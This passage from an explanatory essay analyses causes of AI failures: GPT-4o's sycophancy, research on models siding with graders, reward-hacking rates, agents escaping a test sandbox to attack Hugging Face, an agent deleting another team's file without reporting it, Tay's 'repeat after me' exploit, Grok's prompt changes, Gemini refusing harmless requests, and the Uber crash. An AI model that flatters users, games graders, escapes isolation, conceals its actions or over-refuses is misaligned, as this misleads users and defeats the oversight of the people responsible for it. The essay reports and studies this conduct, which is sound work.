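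Although the software predicted cost well, its stated purpose was to identify patients with complex health needs. It therefore seems to meet the definition of an AI failure, and Raji and colleagues cite it among systems that do not work.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

A chatbot's objective usually combines several proxies. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and is adjusted to make those that score well on a set of reward signals more likely. The signals cover such things as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI changed the mix of signals in the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, overly flattering.

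OpenAI published two post-mortems within about a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on "short-term feedback" and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

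OpenAI did not give the weights of its signals, but invented ones can illustrate the effect. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user approval 0.2, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. In both cases, the approval data can be an accurate record of the buttons people pressed.

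Besides praising people, the model in the real update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

#### The decision to release

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically identify flattery, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company released the new version because of the test results and user feedback, despite the testers' unease, and later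 called this decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to consider blocking a release over behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when user tests look good. It said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations. In its first post-mortem, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which would change the objective itself.

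#### Objective or decision

The change in the reward signals is the best available explanation of why the model flattered people, but it is unproven, and OpenAI says only that the changes "may have played a part". Restoring the old version removed the flattery, which shows that something in the update caused it but not which part. OpenAI could retrain the model without the thumbs signal and compare the two versions, but it does not report such an experiment in either post-mortem.

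Withholding the update would have kept the flattery from the public, but that alone does not show that OpenAI was wrong to release it. As with a decision to build a system, that depends on whether OpenAI had good evidence beforehand or skipped a reasonable check. The testers' unease was fairly weak evidence. OpenAI does not say how often testers felt the same way about updates that turned out well. The lack of a test for flattery is a stronger criticism, because the company had already stated in writing that it did not want flattery and had discussed the risk of it in this model.

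The two explanations also overlap. OpenAI trained the model partly on users' immediate approval and then checked it partly by asking whether users approved. Flattery could raise both scores, so relying on user approval helped both to cause the fault and to hide it. OpenAI might have prevented the flattery by replacing this measure in training alone, or caught it in time by replacing it in the user test alone.

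### Models that side with their grader

A model can learn the wrong goal even when its reward signal is correct. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a computer game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The objective was correct, but the training levels never distinguished reaching the coin from running to the right, so the fault lay at least as much in the data.

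Reinforcement learning grades a model in every round, so the model might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. In one of their examples, a model had to produce a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

Such reasoning is not a reliable measure, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. It may also distrust what it reads in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training. They wrote imitation news articles, papers and textbook passages in which graders reward one style of computer code and the model's developers prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy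 on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated:

grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy uses it)

where the style is the one that graders reward in the first copy's documents. If the first copy uses it 70% of the time and the second 25%, the gap is 45 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap near zero, and one that sides with the developers has a negative gap. Reversing the preferences matters because a model might otherwise use a style more often simply because it has just read a lot about it.

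The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. The gap tended to grow during training, while the model's preferences among authorities other than the grader changed much less. They found a similar pattern for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The late version's decision to keep or break its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

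The researchers also checked the measure on a model that another organisation, Redwood Research, had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tests. That model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less in a second model with similar training, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned the habit less strongly.

These experiments support a causal claim about beliefs, since only the instilled preferences differed between the two copies. The claim about training is weaker because it rests on a single run. The versions of o3 had also received no safety training, so the results do not establish how the model behaved after release. The study does not link the widening gap to particular mistakes in OpenAI's reward signals. Correcting the proxy is necessary but may not be enough if, as Højmark and colleagues argue, even a perfect grader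 could produce a model that behaves badly where it expects no grading.

### How often recent models cheat

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as passing a task's checks while violating its intent. This differs from reward-seeking, and either can occur without the other. A model can skip difficult tests out of fixed habit, without considering any grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as good behaviour earns the reward.

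Reward hacking has already affected outsiders. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. They pursued the score rather than the hacking skill it was meant to measure. Better isolation would also have protected Hugging Face, so the objective was again only one of the causes.

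In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and repeats them several times. The cheating rate is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
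| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives that figure an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance cannot explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

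Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes more than exploiting a badly chosen score. In one run, an agent had to free space in a file store that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The case fits the pattern of a flawed objective, because free space was a poor proxy for a tidy store, but it could equally be a failure to check who owned the file.

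The range of scores suggests that imperfect objectives do not inevitably make models cheat. All these agents faced the same tasks with the same loopholes, but some hardly ever used the loopholes. Much of the difference must come from how the companies built the models, though the scores do not show what they did differently. One company might have corrected the rewards that encouraged cheating, while another might have later trained its model not to cheat. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward bad behaviour, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

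The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a narrower range in July 2026 when it examined five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in cybersecurity tests. It did not prompt any model to cheat, and it counted an action as cheating if the model went beyond the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. The rates ran from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the study. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating and warns that it may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. The institute thinks that cheating depends largely on training methods, not only on a model's capability.

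Low rates of cheating are also hard to interpret because of reward-seeking. A model that has learned to please graders may behave honestly in a test because it recognises that the test rewards honesty. High rates are easier to interpret, but they come from tasks that offer opportunities to cheat, and ordinary work may offer fewer. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints about AI agents. Its software classified 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 43.4% as agents doing more than users had asked.

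An agent's situation can matter as much as its training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat cheated themselves. When agents moved to a new problem with no record of other agents' work, 70% of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. Reading a teammate's work does not change a model's parameters, so the training objective alone cannot explain these differences. Training may have inclined the models to copy their teammates, but an operator who controls what each agent can read could still prevent some of the cheating. Labelling a cheat as rejected was much less effective, because most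 agents still copied it.

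## Chatbots that repeated harmful or false material

A chatbot can pick up an insult or a false claim from what it reads while in use, like the agents that copied their teammates' cheating. Its bad answers can therefore come from sources other than its training data.

### Four places to look

A chatbot's scaffolding almost always puts the user's message into a longer text before passing it to the model. That text usually starts with the system prompt, continues with the conversation so far and may include documents that a search program has just fetched.

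Suppose a library's chatbot tells a visitor that the library opens on Sundays, which it stopped doing last year. The mistake could have come from any of four places:

- training data, if the model learned from web pages that gave the old hours;
- users, if earlier visitors mentioned Sunday opening and the system stored their messages or trained on them;
- operator instructions, if a librarian put the old hours in the system prompt;
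- fetched documents, if the search program found an old notice and added it to the text.

The visitor sees the same sentence in every case. The library's staff can correct the system prompt or delete the notice, then ask the question again. If the answer changes, they have found a cause, but this check fails if the old hours are in two places.

Training can matter even when the error came from somewhere else, because it shapes how a model responds to its input. A differently trained model might have taken the date on the notice into account. People who blame biased training data for a bad answer may therefore mean that the model learned the false or hateful material from its data, a specific claim that evidence can support or undermine. Or they may mean only that a better-trained model would have handled the bad input correctly. That is true of almost every case, so it explains little unless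 the developer could have trained such a model at the time.

### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe in the style of an American aged 18 to 24. Microsoft told Fortune (2016) that it had built Tay by "mining relevant public data" and using material from staff who included improvisational comedians. It described the public data as "modeled, cleaned, and filtered", according to a Verge report carried by Zeus News (2016). Microsoft also promoted Tay as getting smarter the more people talked to it.

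A blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), reconstructed the day from tweets and from posts on 4chan, a message board where many users enjoy provoking people. A thread about Tay began there at 11:00. For almost six hours people baited Tay more or less at random, but the blogger thought this did not corrupt it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered by chance that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan. Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets when it signed off shortly after midnight, and Microsoft began deleting the most offensive ones. A week later the company accidentally put Tay back online during a test. It posted about smoking cannabis and got stuck in a loop, and Microsoft took it down again.

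#### Microsoft's explanations

Microsoft changed its explanation within two days. It first called Tay a machine learning project and said that "as it learns", some of its responses were inappropriate and reflected how people were talking to it. On 25 March Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, instead blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. Lee said that Microsoft had filtered Tay, stress-tested it and studied how different groups of people used it, but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". He accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack, but did not mention the repeat function.

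The failure could have required both the attack and the oversight. The 4chan posts support the claim of coordination, but only from 16:55, after someone had found the weakness, apparently by chance. The attack does not excuse the oversight because, as Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue, a safety mechanism that cannot resist malicious people does not work.

#### Whether the data was to blame

The main example in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* suggests that users got Tay to make hateful remarks by having it repeat them. A user tried to provoke Tay into an antisemitic remark, and Tay declined to comment. The user then started the "repeat after me" game and got Tay to repeat the remark. People also exploited a game in which Tay circled a face in a photograph and added a caption, by giving it a picture of Hitler. The article itself gives the more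 common explanation, that Tay absorbed hate speech from users until it produced such language by itself.

Tay's training data hardly mattered when it repeated a sentence on request, because a version trained on flawless text would have repeated the same sentence. Removing the repeat function or filtering its output would have prevented these tweets. The blogger at first claimed that the repeated phrases entered Tay's vocabulary and resurfaced in other conversations, but withdrew the claim after searching for an example and finding none. The blogger, who never saw Tay's code, suspects that programmers wrote the function as a fixed rule for their own use and forgot to remove it.

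The training data is a more likely cause of the tweets that nobody dictated. When somebody asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The blogger considers this a typical blunder by software that generates sentences from a large collection of text. Tay also called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer", and within the same 15 hours posted "i love feminism now". This material could have come from the public data that Microsoft gathered before the launch or from what users wrote that day. Microsoft could have investigated by putting the Gervais question to a fresh copy of Tay, as it was on Wednesday morning, but outsiders had no such copy.

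Learning from users can corrupt a chatbot. The blog quotes another developer whose bot turned "casually racist" within a day or two, and who used its logs to trace this to one particularly abusive person. BuzzFeed News notes that Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan without comparable trouble. That is weak evidence about Tay, because those bots had different users and worked in different languages. So biased training data did not cause many of Tay's worst tweets, and whether it caused the others is unproven.

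#### What Microsoft could have done

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017) that software which learns from the public always has this sort of weakness, so its developers should expect bad behaviour even if they can't predict its form. The three had published a similar warning in 2008. They treat Tay's abusive output as learned, but users can make a chatbot with a repeat function say abusive things even if it learns nothing.

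Their complaint about supervision holds in either case. They say Microsoft should at least have had people monitor Tay closely on the first day, and Williams and Yampolskiy say that having a person check each tweet before it was posted would have prevented the incident. This is more practical than it sounds. Tay posted about 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or 6,000 an hour. At five seconds per tweet, one person can check 720 an hour, so nine people working at once could have kept up with the average rate. Replies would have been slower, but Microsoft had called Tay an experiment.

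Microsoft had also foreseen some abuse and gave Tay prepared answers on a few sensitive subjects, including Gamergate, a harassment campaign in video gaming. But it left open a function that let users get round this safeguard.

### Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of the social network X. It posted extremist material in two notorious episodes in 2025. Both times, xAI blamed the model's instructions rather than its training.

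#### May 2025

On 14 May Grok's replies to unrelated questions began to mention "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans are victims of an extermination campaign. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked about a player's statistics. According to xAI, somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the change bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised extra checks on what employees could change.

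xAI did not name the employee or publish the altered text. Grok itself told users that its instructions required it to accept the theory as real, but a chatbot can invent an account of its own instructions as easily as anything else.

A change to the prompt fits the evidence well, because Grok inserted South Africa into answers about baseball for a few hours and then stopped. Skewed training data would not normally cause that, though it might have tilted Grok's answers about South Africa for as long as the model was in use. The public has only xAI's word that the change was unauthorised, and the company had given the same explanation for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025). If employees could twice rewrite a public chatbot's instructions without approval, a weak review process also contributed to the failure.

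#### July 2025

On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised late that Friday and blamed an update to code that runs before the model receives its text. The Post Millennial (2025) quotes the company as saying that the update took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and unexpectedly added "deprecated instructions", which xAI no longer intended to use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's statement that these made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. On this account, the failure combined two of the four sources, because bad instructions led Grok to copy bad material from users.

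The update was active for 16 hours. xAI called it "independent of the underlying language model" (KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025) and said it had since removed the old code and restructured the whole system.

After the May episode, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so other people could see when they changed. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the 4 July weekend the company added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Around then, Musk announced that an update had improved Grok "significantly". xAI traced the root cause to a later change, the faulty update on the night of 7 July.

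The timing supports xAI's account of what triggered the failure, since Grok's tirade came within the 16 hours and not over the weekend. But the line added that weekend, which encouraged Grok to be politically incorrect, may also have contributed. Without it, the old instructions that made Grok echo users might have done less damage. xAI could test this by replaying the same posts with each set of instructions removed in turn.

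The promises made in May might not have covered this kind of fault. Extra checks on employees who edit the prompt would not necessarily catch old instructions that a software update adds automatically. Someone would have to inspect the full text sent to the model, which may differ from the version on GitHub.

#### What Grok's training adds

Czopek judges that Grok's training and the material it gathers probably contributed to the hate speech. xAI's claim that the fault was independent of the model is right insofar as the company did not report having to retrain it. But another model given the same instructions and posts might have refused to praise Hitler. It is reasonable to blame the training, because developers commonly train chatbots to refuse hateful requests and xAI could have done more of this. That criticism concerns the model's safeguards and does not show that biased data taught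 Grok to praise Hitler.

Musk raised the possibility of biased data in a post of 13 July, quoted by Maginative (2025), complaining that the internet contains a lot of left-wing nonsense, much less right-wing nonsense and little in between. He offered no measurements. Even if he is right, a left-wing skew in the training data is a poor explanation for praise of Hitler. It could give a company a motive to write instructions that push a chatbot to the right, but Musk did not say in the post that xAI changed the prompt for that reason.

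### Gemini's pictures of people

Google's Gemini chatbot is a clearer case of a correction that went too far. In February 2024, Google added image generation to Gemini. Three weeks later, it stopped the feature from generating pictures of people because some were historically inaccurate or offensive.

Image generators can reproduce a skew in their training data. If 85% of the training pictures labelled "doctor" show white men, a generator trained on them will mostly draw white men when asked for a doctor. To correct this, a company can collect different pictures, train the generator further, or have its software add a phrase such as "of various ethnicities" to each request. Adding the phrase is easy and works well for "a doctor", but it works badly for "a Viking crew" or "a white veterinarian with a dog", because the user has already indicated who should be in the picture.

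In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) writes that Google wanted Gemini to show a range of people when users asked for football players or somebody walking a dog. But its tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, describes the correction only as "tuning". That could mean further training, the hidden instruction that people often describe, or both. Raghavan gives Gemini's worldwide audience as the reason for wanting variety and does not mention skewed training data. Skewed data is still a plausible cause, since a generator that already drew a suitable range of people would not have needed the correction. If so, the data was an indirect cause of the failure, and the badly aimed correction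 was the immediate one.

Removing the correction would have prevented the historically inaccurate pictures but might have brought back the narrow range of people shown as doctors. Balancing the data might not have solved the problem either, because a generator that drew every group equally often in every setting would make the same mistakes about Vikings. A generator has to learn in which settings to vary the people it draws.

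Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attributed the failure partly to weak processes. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), he called the results "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch procedures, more thorough evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Testing the system on a short list of historical requests would probably have exposed the problem before release.

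### AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, written summaries that appear with its search results, to everyone in the United States. Within days people were sharing absurd answers, including advice to eat rocks and to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

AI Overviews combine a language model with Google's ordinary ranking system, which finds relevant pages, and the summaries are supposed to include only information that top results support. Google's *AI Overviews*, the company's account of the errors, says that the summaries therefore don't generally "hallucinate", or make things up. When they are wrong, the system has usually misread the question or a web page, or little good information exists.

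Google's AI Overview advised eating rocks in response to the question "How many rocks should I eat?", which almost nobody had asked before. Few serious pages discuss this, a gap that Google calls a "data void". The Overview summarised and linked to one of the only pages on the subject, a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. The advice to put glue on pizza came from a joke on a discussion forum.

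A data void resembles unrepresentative training data because both involve too few good examples of something. Here, though, the gap was in the pages available to the search system when the question was asked. Without the satirical page, the Overview would have had no such advice to summarise. Training could still have helped by making the model better at recognising jokes, as a person reading the page probably would have recognised this one. The main error was to treat a page's relevance to the question as a sign that it was reliable. Relevant pages are reliable for most questions, but the satire about eating rocks was highly relevant and unreliable as advice.

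Google made more than a dozen changes, mostly to which questions got an Overview and which pages an Overview could use. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and user-written advice, and showed fewer Overviews for the kinds of question where they had not been helpful.

Google had tested the feature before release with typical questions, red-teaming and a share of real search traffic. A sample of typical questions is unlikely to include one that almost nobody asks. After the first examples spread, people seem to have gone looking for strange questions, which shifted the distribution of questions away from what Google had tested. Google also says that many screenshots were fake, including some of dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars and smoking during pregnancy.

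### Why false answers sound right

Language models can also produce falsehoods that appear in no document. Raghavan describes these hallucinations as "a known challenge" with every large language model. They arise because models are trained to predict the next words, whether or not those words are true.

A chatbot can state falsehoods even when its training data is accurate and unbiased. Suppose the data includes thousands of accurate, unbiased short biographies, and one of them mentions that an obscure chemist was born on 9 May. The model learns reliably from the thousands that a date follows the words "was born on", but it may learn almost nothing from the single mention about which date belongs to this chemist. When a user asks for the chemist's birthday, the model may assign a 99% probability to a date coming next, but spread that probability thinly over all 365 days. The chatbot then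 picks one. The sentence is fluent because fluency depends on patterns that occur thousands of times in the data, but the date is almost certainly wrong.

Later training can teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it would otherwise guess, but a badly chosen objective can discourage this. If a developer awards one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly scores 0.1 points on average by guessing, instead of zero. If a wrong answer loses a point and "I don't know" still scores zero, a guess that is right with probability p scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so guessing is the better strategy only when p is above 0.5. As with GPT-4o's flattery, the reward can favour an answer that sounds good over an honest one.

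A chatbot's measured error rate depends on which questions the testers ask and how they count refusals. A chatbot that answers 60 of 100 questions and gets six of those answers wrong has an error rate of 6% per question, or 10% per answer. Google published neither rate when it explained the errors in AI Overviews in 2024. It said the Overviews were "on par" in accuracy with featured snippets, an older feature that displays key information from web pages, but gave no number for either. It also said that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an Overview led to a violation of its content policies, but that figure covers harmful or obscene content, not factual mistakes in general. Neither statement can be used to estimate how often current systems state falsehoods.

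### Air Canada's chatbot

A small-claims case from British Columbia has become a standard example of hallucination, although nobody has established that the chatbot hallucinated. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the airline's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars in total and applied for a partial refund six days after the death. Air Canada refused it, though an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

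*Into the Abyss*, an essay from Harvard University's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, attributes Air Canada's loss to "a chatbot's confabulations". But the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records that the airline provided no information about what kind of chatbot it was. The chatbot's answer could have come from a language model, an old version of the policy or a script an employee had written incorrectly. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many companies still used scripted chatbots, so a human error in a prepared answer is at least as likely as a hallucination. With so little information, the case can't count as evidence for or against biased training data.

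Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and Moffatt lost money as a result. The tribunal could decide all five without knowing how the chatbot worked. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer.

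Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the company was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply.

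The airline also pointed out that the link led to the correct policy. Rivers answered that Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, or why they should trust the page more than the chatbot. The airline also did not supply the contract terms it wanted to rely on. Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

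Sookman (2024), a commentary on the ruling, describes it as an incremental development of the law, which had previously dealt with liability for automated tools that follow a fixed program. In practice, a company can be liable for its chatbot's wrong answer even if the company cannot say where the answer came from.

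## Self-driving and driver-assistance crashes

Nobody established why Air Canada's chatbot gave the wrong answer. A crash involving an automated car usually leaves better evidence, because the car records in detail what its sensors detected and how its software responded. Investigators can often identify the exact step at which the software went wrong. They have more difficulty judging how much that error contributed to the crash, because many of the cars in the best-known crashes had a person at the wheel who was supposed to be watching the road.

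### From sensing to braking

A self-driving car repeats a chain of five steps many times a second:

1. Sensing: cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, detect the objects around the car.
2. Classification: software labels each object, for instance as a vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicycle.
3. Prediction: software estimates where each object will go next, using its label and its earlier positions.
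4. Planning: software chooses a path and a speed that avoid those predicted positions.
5. Control: the car steers, accelerates or brakes to follow the plan.

An error at one step affects the later ones. Suppose the sensors detect an object at the kerb, then 1.5 metres into the road a second later, then 3 metres in after another second. It is crossing at 1.5 metres per second, so in two more seconds it will be 6 metres from the kerb, perhaps in front of the car. Software that has only the last position cannot tell whether the object is moving. It may plan a path that would be safe if the object were stationary, and the car may then hit a person who is walking.

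### The person at the wheel

Engineers commonly describe automation in cars with six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road all the time and be ready to take over. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. Robotaxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, drive themselves with nobody at the wheel. Test vehicles can fall between the two when a company is developing a car to drive itself but still needs a person to catch its mistakes.

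People are bad at supervising a machine that usually works. Their attention declines, which is called automation complacency, and the problem tends to get worse as the machine gets better. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 20, and a driver who is used to this misses only 1% of the mistakes. The car will crash on one trip in 2,000. Engineers then improve the car until it makes a dangerous mistake on only one trip in 1,000. The driver, who now goes for months without having to do anything, starts looking at a phone and misses half of the mistakes. The car still crashes on one trip in 2,000, although it makes dangerous mistakes 50 times less often.

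### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system. An operator in the driver's seat, the only one in the vehicle, was supposed to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data.

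| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
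| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Detects an emergency but holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The SUV was travelling at about 44 mph when it first detected Herzberg, and it hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

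#### Why the software predicted the wrong path

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software never recognized that she was walking across the road. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would move along that lane, and that an object labelled "other" would stay still. These predictions placed her outside the SUV's path until she was almost in front of it.

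Uber's software also didn't account for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. It could sometimes predict such a path from a pedestrian's speed, but only while it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label. A shortage of people pushing bicycles in the training data might explain why, but that is conjecture. There is better evidence that the rule that discarded her positions was a cause. Uber's engineers chose that rule, and without it the software could have tracked her steady sideways movement whatever label it gave her.

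Uber could have foreseen the need to allow for pedestrians crossing the road outside crosswalks. Its test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators said they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and it used motorised dummies to train operators for these encounters.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In a simulation of the crash, the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. This is good evidence that better software could have prevented the crash, though Uber ran the simulation itself. The simulation does not show which change was decisive, because the new version also classified her correctly.

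#### The missing second of braking

When the software detected the emergency, it delayed any response for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the vehicle brake violently. During the delay, the software was supposed to check that the hazard was real, or the operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not warn the operator that the delay had begun.

The system also limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what police found the SUV could achieve on that road, and limited how quickly the braking could build up. If it could not avoid a collision within those limits, it did not brake hard to make the collision less severe.

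Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. A rough calculation suggests that immediate braking, under the same braking limits, would have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. Uber later let the braking build up four times as fast. Combined with immediate braking, that change would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph.

A correct prediction slightly earlier would have made emergency braking unnecessary. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to clear the SUV, which takes about half a second at a normal walking pace. By another rough calculation, the SUV could have arrived half a second later by braking at less than half of its braking limit from 2.6 seconds before impact. At that point, the software had just relabelled her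 as a bicycle and predicted that she would stay still.

#### The safeguard Uber switched off

The Volvo came with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. This system was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because both used radar on the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one of two conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the crossing on a test track with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

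Uber later moved its radar to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system should control the brakes. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The technical obstacle was real, but Uber could have overcome it before the crash.

#### The operator

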